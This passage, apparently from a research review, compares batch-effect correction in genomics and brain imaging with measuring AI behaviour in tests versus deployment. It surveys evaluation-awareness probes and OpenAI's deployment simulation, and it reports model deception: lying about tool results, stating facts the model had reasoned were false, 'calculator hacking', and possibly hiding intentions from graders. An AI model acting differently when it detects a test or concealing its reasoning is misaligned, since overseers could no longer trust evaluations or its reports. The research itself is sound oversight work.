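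| | ComBat | ComBat+Cor |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected genes with p below 0.05 | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Genes listed at a 5% false discovery rate | 3,264 | 2,001 |
| False alarms among the listed genes | 1,286 | 75 |
| Real differences found | 98.9% | 96.3% |

One-step correction also kept the false positive rate near 5% in these conditions. When batches differed greatly in spread, its false positive rate rose to about 8%, and it detected only about 90% of the real differences. Ordinary ComBat detected 98% in that setting, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. ComBat+Cor became too conservative there, so neither it nor one-step correction is best for every dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary ComBat for balanced designs.

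In the glatiramer data, they found 1,928 differing genes with ComBat and none with ComBat+Cor, though they note that some have been found with other models. The data do not show how many genes respond differently to the two drugs. *A narrative review on the safety of glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (2025) still cites the original finding as evidence of variability between the generic and Copaxone.

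Nygaard and colleagues mainly advise researchers to spread the groups evenly across batches before collecting any data. If it is too late for that, they recommend including batch in the test where possible. Otherwise, researchers can treat the results as a ranked list of candidates for further study and give less weight to the p-values.

### Mouse and human tissues

A dispute over mouse and human gene activity shows how little a correction can achieve when batch and group overlap almost completely. In 2014 the Mouse ENCODE Consortium, a large project to map how the mouse genome works, reported that a tissue's gene activity was more like that of other tissues in the same species than that of the same tissue in the other species. Madhusoodanan explains in *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* that gene activity in a mouse heart, for example, was more like that in a mouse liver than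 that in a human heart. The result contradicted most earlier work and cast doubt on the mouse as a model for human disease.

Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, used labels in the raw data files to work out how the laboratory had processed the samples. The laboratory had sequenced 13 tissues from each species in five batches, and only one batch contained both species. When Gilad and Mizrahi-Man applied ComBat, the samples grouped mainly by tissue instead of by species.

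That result does not show that tissue matters more. Two referees, Michael Eisen and Rafael Irizarry, pointed out that batch and species were so closely aligned that removing the batch effect was bound to remove most of any species effect too. Gilad agreed that correction was "futile" with this design. The paper calls the original conclusions "unwarranted, not wrong".

The original team resequenced the samples so that species and sequencing batch no longer overlapped, and the samples still grouped by species. Vence reports in *Week in Review* that Michael Snyder, one of the team, was not convinced that the reanalysis affected their results. The new data rule out the sequencing run as the whole explanation. But the referees noted other differences that still coincided with species. The human and mouse samples seemed to have been handled differently before sequencing, and most came from opposite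 sexes. Resequencing the same samples could not remove either difference.

Other researchers tried to avoid the problem by comparing only samples from different studies. *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies* (2015) compared 95 samples of five common tissues from 11 species, and they clustered perfectly by tissue. This is good evidence for those five tissues, but it doesn't settle whether samples from a wider range of organs would do the same. The original team had argued that earlier studies favoured clustering by tissue because they looked at a few highly specialized organs, and *Gene-specific patterns of expression variation across organs and species* (2016) notes that the species pattern appeared in a larger panel of organs.

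### When to give no answer

Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, propose a rule for deciding whether to correct for batch effects. They define a batch effect causally, as the difference between the reading a person had at one site and the reading the same person would have had at another. Since most people visit only one site, researchers have to estimate the missing reading from similar people at other sites.

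This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the comparison had some chance of being scanned at each site. It also requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else affects both where they were scanned and what the scan shows. Researchers can check for overlap in the characteristics they recorded, but they have to argue that the second condition holds.

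ComBat does not require sites to overlap in age, because it can extend a fitted line to ages that a site never scanned. This can go wrong even with identical scanners. For example, cortical thickness might stay constant until 65 and then fall by 0.01 mm a year. Suppose one site scans people evenly from age 20 to 50, and another scans the same number evenly from 50 to 80. A regression with a single straight line for age and a shift for each site would estimate that the second scanner reads about 0.04 mm too high. Correcting for this shift would make every older person's cortex look thinner than it is.

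Bridgeford and colleagues' method first discards people whose characteristics make them very unlikely to appear at one of the sites. It then matches each remaining person at a reference site with similar people elsewhere and fits ComBat to the matched groups. Researchers can then apply the correction to unmatched people within the same range of characteristics. If fewer than 30 people remain after matching, the software returns no estimate, though the authors describe 30 as a convention rather than a strict limit.

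In simulations where the outcome changed linearly with age, ordinary ComBat worked at any level of overlap. When the relationship was curved and overlap was poor, ComBat could leave the sites as far apart as before. The matching method removed nearly all the difference and did not create differences where there had been none.

Bridgeford and colleagues then compared 27 brain-imaging datasets covering more than 1,700 people, using age, sex and continent as the recorded characteristics. Of the 351 possible pairs of datasets, 242 overlapped too little in these characteristics to be compared. One pair consisted of an all-female dataset and an all-male one with no ages in common. The method found a batch effect in 66% of the other 109 pairs. A conventional test found no differences between datasets with little or no overlap, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the sites agreed.

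The drawback of returning no answer is that conclusions then cover only people who resemble those at both sites. Matching on three characteristics may also miss others that matter, and real data have no known true values to check the result against. But the rule prevents a lack of evidence from being mistaken for evidence of no batch effect. *Benchmarking batch-effect correction in clinical bead-based multiplex immunoassays*, a 2026 study of blood tests, similarly does not treat the variation between batches as purely technical, because its batches contained different patients and shared no samples.

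### Each kind of task in both contexts

The same arithmetic applies to comparing a model's behavior in evaluation and deployment. The two contexts are the groups, and the kind of task takes the place of the batch. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts from each context. In evaluation, 990 involve a temptation to misbehave and 10 are routine, while in deployment the numbers are reversed. Each kind of task contributes 1/(1/990 + 1/10) = 9.9, so the effective size is 19.8, compared with a nominal size of 500. With these 2,000 transcripts, the developer can estimate the difference in behavior about as precisely as with 80 transcripts if both contexts had the same mix of tasks.

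This calculation still assumes that the gap is the same for both kinds of task, which was not true in the earlier sabotage example. If the gaps differ, the developer needs enough tempting tasks from both contexts to estimate the gap for those tasks separately, and 10 from deployment would rarely be enough.

Each kind of task therefore has to appear in both evaluation and deployment. If dangerous requests appear only in tests, the developer can still estimate the gap in behavior between the two settings for routine work, but should give no estimate for dangerous requests. Applying the routine estimate to them would repeat the mistake of extending a line to ages that a site never scanned.

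Matching the tasks can leave other differences in place, as resequencing the mouse and human samples did. For example, grading and prompt format may still differ between the contexts. Format can mislead a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. If every test prompt is multiple-choice and every deployment prompt is a conversation, a probe trained to detect tests may have learned only to detect multiple-choice questions.

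## Probes for evaluation awareness that detected question format

Researchers have used probes on the activations of open models to argue that these models recognize tests, and that larger models do so better. But some of this evidence may only show that the probes detect exam questions.

### Building a probe

Most later work copies a method from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with 80 layers, the stages of processing that a text passes through in turn. Each layer has an activation for every token. The method takes five steps:

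1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Nguyen and colleagues used 203 questions about whether the model was being evaluated, and gave each question opposite answers in two copies.
2. At a chosen layer, record the activation at the answer. Average it over the copies that indicate a test, and separately over the copies that indicate deployment.
3. Subtract the deployment average from the test average and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction.
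4. Score a new prompt by multiplying its activations by the direction, number by number, adding up the products and averaging over tokens.
5. Choose a threshold that separates test from deployment scores.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a test average of (5, 2) and a deployment average of (2, 6). The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A prompt with an average activation of (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The test average scores 1.4 and the deployment average scores −3.6, so the prompt's score is closer to the test average's. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

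Nguyen and colleagues scored their probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The probe they chose for further work reached an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length alone, and 0.598 for a count of special characters. They concluded that the model represents the difference between evaluation and deployment, and that the probe was not merely using surface clues.

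They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that test for deception. It classified between 37% and 100% of each set as tests. They took this as a sign that existing safety tests look artificial to models. They also noticed that the probe tended to classify more structured prompts as tests, and that it misclassified real users' questions that resembled maths problems.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each model's score was the distance of its AUC from 0.5 at its best layer. The scores appeared to follow a power law, in which each doubling of model size multiplies the score by the same factor. They argued that developers could use this trend to forecast the behaviour of larger models.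 They left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size, and suspected that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used almost the same method on 11 models, with more sizes per family, and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorized the scoring prompts and found none.

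### Crossing format with context

Some probes learn from benchmark questions on one side and chat messages on the other, so neither format appears in both contexts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, added the two missing combinations, which gave four kinds of prompt:

- **Benchmark tests** came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three collections of exam-style questions.
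- **Conversational requests** were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats between users and ChatGPT.
- **Benchmark-style requests** were ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems, without mentioning a test.
- **Conversational tests** were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on only benchmark tests and conversational requests, using 1,076 of each with matched lengths, and a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. Both were logistic regressions, which learn a weight for each number in the activation, and both used the activation at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that each probe classified as evaluations.

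| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0% | 100% |
| Conversational requests | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmark-style requests | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified nearly all the reformatted user requests as evaluations, at almost the same rate in every layer that Devbunova reported. Putting requests into formal, academic language without changing their structure left the rate at about 0%, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone. An early version of the rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing the answers raised the rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

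The results for conversational tests are harder to interpret. Without the question that follows it, an opening line from MuTual is ordinary conversation, and a person could hardly tell that it came from a benchmark. Missing these prompts is therefore not a serious fault in the standard probe, and the other probe's 100% looks too high. All the deployment prompts came originally from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did, so that probe could have succeeded by recognizing ShareGPT's usual topics or MuTual's short lines. Devbunova tested it on prompts held out from training, but these came from the same collections as the training prompts. Holding out a whole collection would have been a stricter test.

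The experiment also covers only one fairly small model. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, so training on all four kinds of prompt did not produce a general detector of tests. A developer who relied on either probe would conclude that these safety tests looked like real use. Devbunova claims only that probes trained in the standard way fail to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

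This criticism does not apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' probe, because the two copies in each training pair contain the same question, so the probe was not trained on a contrast between benchmarks and chat. However, the 400 prompts they scored it on do contrast benchmarks with chat.

### What the scoring prompts reveal

In those 400 prompts, the test items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts alone, without a language model's activations, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Nguyen and colleagues had checked prompt length and special characters, but those capture far less of this difference.

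Noël then tested how well a meaningless direction would score. Noël used Manek's method and prompt pairs but randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as the test answer, so the resulting direction no longer represented evaluation. Across four Qwen 2.5 models and two prompt formats, these scrambled directions achieved 70% to 116% of the published scores. No model's unscrambled direction clearly outscored its scrambled ones in both formats.

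Part of the reason is that the published score comes from the best layer. Even if every layer's score is due to chance, the best of 24 or more will usually be well away from 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues picked their probe as the best of 80 but tested a random direction at only one layer, so the random direction's score of 0.517 was too low a baseline.

### Identical tasks, 36 wordings

Researchers who build a probe also have to decide how to tell the model that it is in a test. Noël wrote six notices describing an evaluation and six describing deployment, and placed them before identical tasks. Pairing each evaluation notice with each deployment notice gave 36 probes per model.

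Three of these pairs share an evaluation notice about a supervised trial and differ only in the deployment notice. The table shows the scores for four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with these three pairs, again as distances from an AUC of 0.5. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment notice | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation |
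|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the agent notice would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who chose the private chat would report the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Chaudhary et al. and Manek reported conflicting trends, both within this range.

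When Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the scoring prompts, the two sets of slopes agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. So although a correlation over four models is usually too noisy to trust, each wording has its own trend, which a fresh set of test items would largely reproduce. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also had both positive and negative trends. Positive ones were more common, up to 83% in one family, so larger models may have some tendency to score higher. Noël wrote the 36 wordings to cover a range of possibilities, and they may vary more than the ones researchers would normally choose.

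#### Why more test items do not help

Variance measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its average, and a variance component is the part of that spread due to one source. Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one wording and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. Both models average 0.15, and so do both wordings, so neither source contributes to the variance on its own. All the variance comes from the interaction between them, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the model.

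Noël's data were close to this extreme. Differences between the four Qwen 2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in their scores.

In the example, more test items would pin down each of the four scores more precisely. A researcher using only the first wording would then become more confident that A is ahead of B, and one using only the second would become more confident of the reverse. More wordings do help, because the interaction favours different models with different wordings and tends to average out. The standard formula for this is

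reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(k × n)).

Here M is the variance between models, W is the interaction between models and wordings, I is the interaction between models and test items, and R is the remainder. The researcher averages over k wordings and n sets of items. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of variance in the averaged scores that comes from lasting differences between models. Raising n shrinks the last two terms but does not change W/k.

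In Noël's data, W was 13.4 times as large as I. Reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one set of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, still below 0.80, a conventional standard for comparing models. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would meet that standard if models differ as much as the published scores imply, but the measured differences between these four models were much smaller. With so few models, all these figures are rough.

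Unreported details of the procedure also affected the results. Noël tried 12 versions of the method that fitted the published description but differed in details such as whether to skip blank tokens. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point, the line endings in a text file reversed the direction of a main result.

Measurements made by asking the model outright have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that the best questions for one model can work poorly for another, and that using the same questions for every model lowered the AUC by up to 0.08.

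The size trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported weakened only slightly when Noël corrected for the advantage of picking the best layer, with the correlation with model size falling from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël did not test scrambled directions or other wordings on those 15 models, so the trend may be specific to the wording used rather than a general property of the models. Manek had also reported that the signal peaks in later layers in small models and in earlier layers in large ones. However, the peak's location is poorly defined, since resampling the test items typically moved it across about a quarter of a model's layers.

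### What models represent, say and do

Two 2026 papers on open models compare probes with what models say and do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in topic, style and length. In each pair, one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it it is talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe separated the honesty benchmark MASK from real ChatGPT conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, and random directions did worse.

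Training on matched pairs is better than training on benchmarks and chat. But the prompts used for scoring still differ in topic, style and length, as the paper acknowledges, so the AUC may partly reflect those differences. The signal was also present in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. This could mean that evaluation awareness develops early, but a network trained to predict text would have to represent differences in style anyway.

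At least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK didn't mention being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention it. The correlations stayed below 0.19 and were mostly no better than those for random directions. Some of this weakness is unavoidable when mentions are so rare. In the model that mentioned tests most often, about 6% of the time, even a probe that ranked all those responses highest would have reached a correlation of only about 0.41. The low correlations therefore can't show whether the models recognized tests silently or the probe was measuring something else.

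*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* gave Devbunova's four kinds of prompt to a range of open models and asked them to identify the evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored an AUC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, which is no better than guessing. It classified nearly everything in benchmark format as an evaluation, including the reformatted user requests. The best model reached only 0.622 on the same prompts.

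The model made the same mistakes as the standard probe, which makes the 94.5% harder to interpret. Devbunova counts those classifications as errors because the requests came from real users. But most people would take a question with four lettered options for a test, and the model apparently classified it as one too. If the probe is meant to detect whether the model represents a prompt as a test, it may have been right. It may equally have detected only the lettered options, and we can't tell which from its training data.

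The same paper argues that the internal signal does not depend on format. Its main evidence is a probe that kept an AUC of at least 0.98 when rewritten prompts cut one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. However, the rewrites only added text before or after each question, and they used the dataset on which Noël's word counter had scored 0.993. A probe could therefore do this well by recognizing the vocabulary.

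Better evidence comes from probes that the paper built with Nguyen and colleagues' method and tested on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt. In ten Gemma models, these probes reached AUCs between 0.63 and 0.75, so some information remained when format no longer distinguished evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. But these are also best-layer scores, and the average across layers was close to 0.5. The evaluation and deployment prompts still came from different collections.

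To test behaviour, the researchers added notices to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% with no notice, 12.2% when the notice described a real situation, and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Both notices made the models more cautious, and their averages differed by only 1 percentage point, so on average the models seem to have responded more to being told that the request mattered than to being told it was a test. Individual models changed much more, by up to 44 points.

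None of the six measures could substitute for another, since only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. That correlation showed that models that were better at recognizing test transcripts changed their compliance less when the notices changed. A model's probe score was unrelated to how well it recognized tests. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers study that separately, by pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction.

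Models may still represent evaluation itself. The frontier models that Li and colleagues tested could often tell tests from real use when asked, so their activations must have contained the information they relied on. But a probe can do well without finding that information if it is trained or scored on test and real-use prompts that differ in format. Including every combination of format and context addresses part of this problem. Using several prompt collections for each combination, and several wordings, would address more of it.

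Researchers also need to know which prompts the model itself took for tests, and they can't learn this from a prompt's origin. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) recorded this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using ten linear probes and two other methods built on the original model. None predicted it reliably, although the model was relying on obvious cues.

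## People scanned at twelve sites, and conversations replayed before release

Even with matched groups or prompt formats, a comparison still involves different people or different conversations. A stricter design scans the same people, called travelling subjects, at each site, or continues the same conversation in both a test and real use. Researchers in Japan have scanned the brains of travelling subjects, and OpenAI uses a related method to forecast how a new model will behave after release.

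### Nine men and 12 sites

In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) studied functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. They divided the brain into 268 regions and measured the connectivity of all 35,778 pairs while each person lay at rest. Their main dataset included 805 people from nine sites, of whom 482 were healthy and the others had depression, autism, schizophrenia or obsessive-compulsive disorder. More than 30% of the connections differed significantly between sites.

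These differences could come from measurement bias, caused by the equipment and its settings, and from sampling bias, caused by whom each site recruits. One hospital may attract older volunteers, for example, or patients with a different form of depression. Researchers usually want to remove measurement bias and keep sampling bias, which reflects real differences between people. But they can't separate the two using the main dataset, because each site scanned its own people on its own machine.

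Yamashita and colleagues therefore sent nine healthy men, aged 24 to 32, to 12 sites, including all nine in the main dataset. The 411 scanning sessions contain measurement bias but no sampling bias, because the same people went everywhere. The analysis joins the two datasets with a pair of equations. For a person in the main dataset,

connectivity = average + measurement bias + sampling bias + effect of diagnosis + noise,

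and for a traveller,

connectivity = average + measurement bias + the traveller's own deviation + noise.

A site's measurement bias has the same value in both equations, so the travellers' scans help estimate it for everyone else. Suppose the travellers average 0.30 at site A and 0.40 at site B for one connection, while the sites' own healthy volunteers average 0.30 and 0.46. Of the 0.16 difference between the volunteers, 0.10 comes from the scanners and 0.06 from recruitment. A correction that subtracted the full 0.16 would erase a real difference between the two groups.

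To give a unique answer, the regression requires the measurement biases and the sampling biases each to average zero across sites, and it penalizes large estimates. Without that penalty, sites with a high measurement bias tended to get a low sampling bias. This pattern was an artefact, since it appeared even when the researchers shuffled the site labels. The regression also can't separate the effect of autism from sampling bias, because only one site scanned autistic people. The estimated effect therefore includes whatever was unusual about that site's recruits.

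The table gives the typical size of each effect, measured as its standard deviation across all the connections.

| Source of difference | Size |
|---|---|
| Individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, healthy volunteers | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, patients with depression | 0.021 |

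Changing the scanner typically altered connectivity more than having one of these disorders did. Yamashita and colleagues describe sampling bias as comparable to the disorders' effects. It was somewhat smaller on average, but at least one site's sampling bias exceeded the effect of depression. The scanner setting that determines the direction of image distortion contributed most to measurement bias, followed by the scanner's manufacturer.

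They also asked whether a site could remove its sampling bias by scanning more people. If every site recruits from one population, sampling bias is only the luck of the draw, and its variance is

ξ²/N,

where ξ² is the variance between people and N is the number scanned. If each site draws on its own subpopulation, the variance is

ξ²/N + σ²,

where σ² is the variance between subpopulations. More scanning shrinks the first term but leaves σ² unchanged. The second formula fitted the data better and more accurately predicted the bias at a site left out of the fit. With only six sites, the advantage in prediction was barely significant (p = 0.047). If it holds, a study learns more about the general population by adding sites than by adding people at the sites it has.

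### Subtracting only the scanner's effect

The resulting correction subtracts the estimated measurement bias and leaves sampling bias alone. To test it, Yamashita and colleagues split each dataset in half, estimated the bias in one half, subtracted it from the other, and measured how much remained. Measurement bias fell by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. The ratio of signal (differences between people or between diagnoses) to measurement bias rose by about 40%, also compared with 3% for ComBat.

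The 29% reduction in bias and the 40% rise in the ratio of signal to bias are nearly the same result. If the bias falls to 71% of its former size and the signal stays the same, the ratio rises by a factor of 1/0.71, or 1.41. The 40% figure mainly confirms that the correction did not remove real differences along with the bias.

The comparison with ComBat was also uneven, because only the travelling-subject correction could learn from the travellers' scans. The same nine men appeared in both halves, so the 29% doesn't measure how well the correction works for anyone else. In a separate test on people from outside the main dataset, ComBat gave the best depression classifier and the best age predictions, but its schizophrenia classifier did worse than one built on uncorrected data. The travelling-subject correction improved on uncorrected data in all three cases.

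The regression assumes that a scanner affects everyone's measurements in the same way, but data from nine healthy young men can't show whether that holds for women, older people or patients. The method is also expensive, and it doesn't extend to scanners that no traveller has visited. The group later built a depression classifier, described in *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues, 2020). They used travelling subjects to correct data from the four training sites, but they had no travellers' scans from the test sites, so they used ComBat there. The classifier was right about 70% of the time at the test sites.

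### Replaying real conversations

Travelling subjects should be cheaper in AI, since a developer can copy a model and run it in many settings. The hard part is to obtain realistic settings before anyone uses the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took them from conversations with the previous model. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

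1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use its rate in the replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

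The team applied this method to releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the final reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and the sample excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with file attachments. In Yamashita and colleagues' terms, the sample covers one subpopulation, and adding more conversations from that subpopulation would reveal little about others.

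Grading conversations the same way before and after release makes the forecasts checkable, but a match between the forecast and observed rates does not show that the graders are accurate. Several of the 20 categories depend on reading the model's written reasoning. If a model stopped writing down its intentions, the graders could miss the same deception both before and after release, and the two rates would still match.

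### Forecasts and actual rates

Williams and colleagues first tested whether simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

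Three of the baseline's six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had scored zero on those prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. In the ten cases where it did predict a direction, it was right seven times and simulation was right nine times. Part of simulation's advantage is therefore that it could detect a behaviour the baseline did not. Across all tracked categories with changes this large, including deceptive behaviour, simulation was right 84% of the time.

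Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The errors varied widely, as these examples per 100,000 replies show.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
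| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is in the first row, where lying about tools more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Its worst failure, in the last row, was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, while assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

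Across all 20 categories, simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same. It came closer in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66) on the main statistical score, which measures how surprising the real counts were under each forecast. Its score fell furthest behind on stating facts that the model had reasoned were false, where it forecast a fall and the rate rose, and next furthest on calculator hacking. Simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't use this pattern to choose the better method for each category, because they don't know in advance which rates will change.

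Some of the forecasts behind these results were also made after release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved their simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the real rates. The first set did not significantly beat either baseline, but the April set beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). The team later found errors in the analysis, and correcting them weakened that result (p = 0.047). Because they made the corrections after seeing the results, they advise against treating the final figure as confirmation.

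The automated search for new misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later simulation of that release showed the search would have found it beforehand. OpenAI has since made the forecasts part of its routine safety reporting. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI gives the expected share of unsafe outputs in each category, before other safeguards act on them.

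### Two sources of error

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can fail because the replay differs technically from real use, or because GPT-5.4's users have different conversations from GPT-5.2's. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / actual rate).

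The first ratio keeps the replay system fixed and changes the conversations. The second, which Williams and colleagues call environment fidelity, keeps the source of the conversations fixed and compares the replay with real use. It is the closest equivalent of a travelling subject, since the same model answers the same kind of conversation in two settings.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect replay, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

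Environment error resembles measurement bias, and the change in conversations resembles sampling bias. A researcher normally wants to keep a hospital's unusual patients in the data, because those patients are real, but a developer forecasting one release wants to remove both kinds of error. The conversations are also less independent of their origin than the travellers were. A traveller's brain doesn't carry traces of the last scanner, but each opening may contain earlier replies by the old model, which influenced what the user wrote next.

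The two cases also differ in when the correction becomes available. Once Yamashita and colleagues had measured a scanner's bias, they could subtract it from any later patient's scan, but a new model's environment error is unknown until after release. The developer could borrow the previous model's error, as ComBat would borrow a shift, and the published rates allow a rough check of this approach. GPT-5.2's simulated rate for harassment was 37.6 and its actual rate was 56.0, a ratio of 1.49. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by 1.49 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. Doing the same for all nine kinds of disallowed content improves four forecasts, worsens three and barely changes two. Some of the replay's bias seems to carry over from one model to the next, but not reliably enough to correct for it this way.

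The conversations also changed over time. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

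### Whether models recognize a replay

Replayed conversations should look less like tests than conversations written for an evaluation, because their prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using separate copies of the model to classify complete transcripts as evaluations or real use. The classifier labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork, and 5.1% of transcripts from simulated deployment.

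Two other measures, based on the model's reasoning during the task, gave similar results. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. It explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of those tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

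A model can behave differently in replays and real use even if it labels both as tests at similar rates, because a technical difference can change its behaviour without making the situation look like a test. GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking differed at least eightfold between replay and real use, although the earlier GPT-5.2 had labelled replays as tests no more often than real conversations.

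#### Simulated tools

Sessions with coding agents are harder to replay than chats. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

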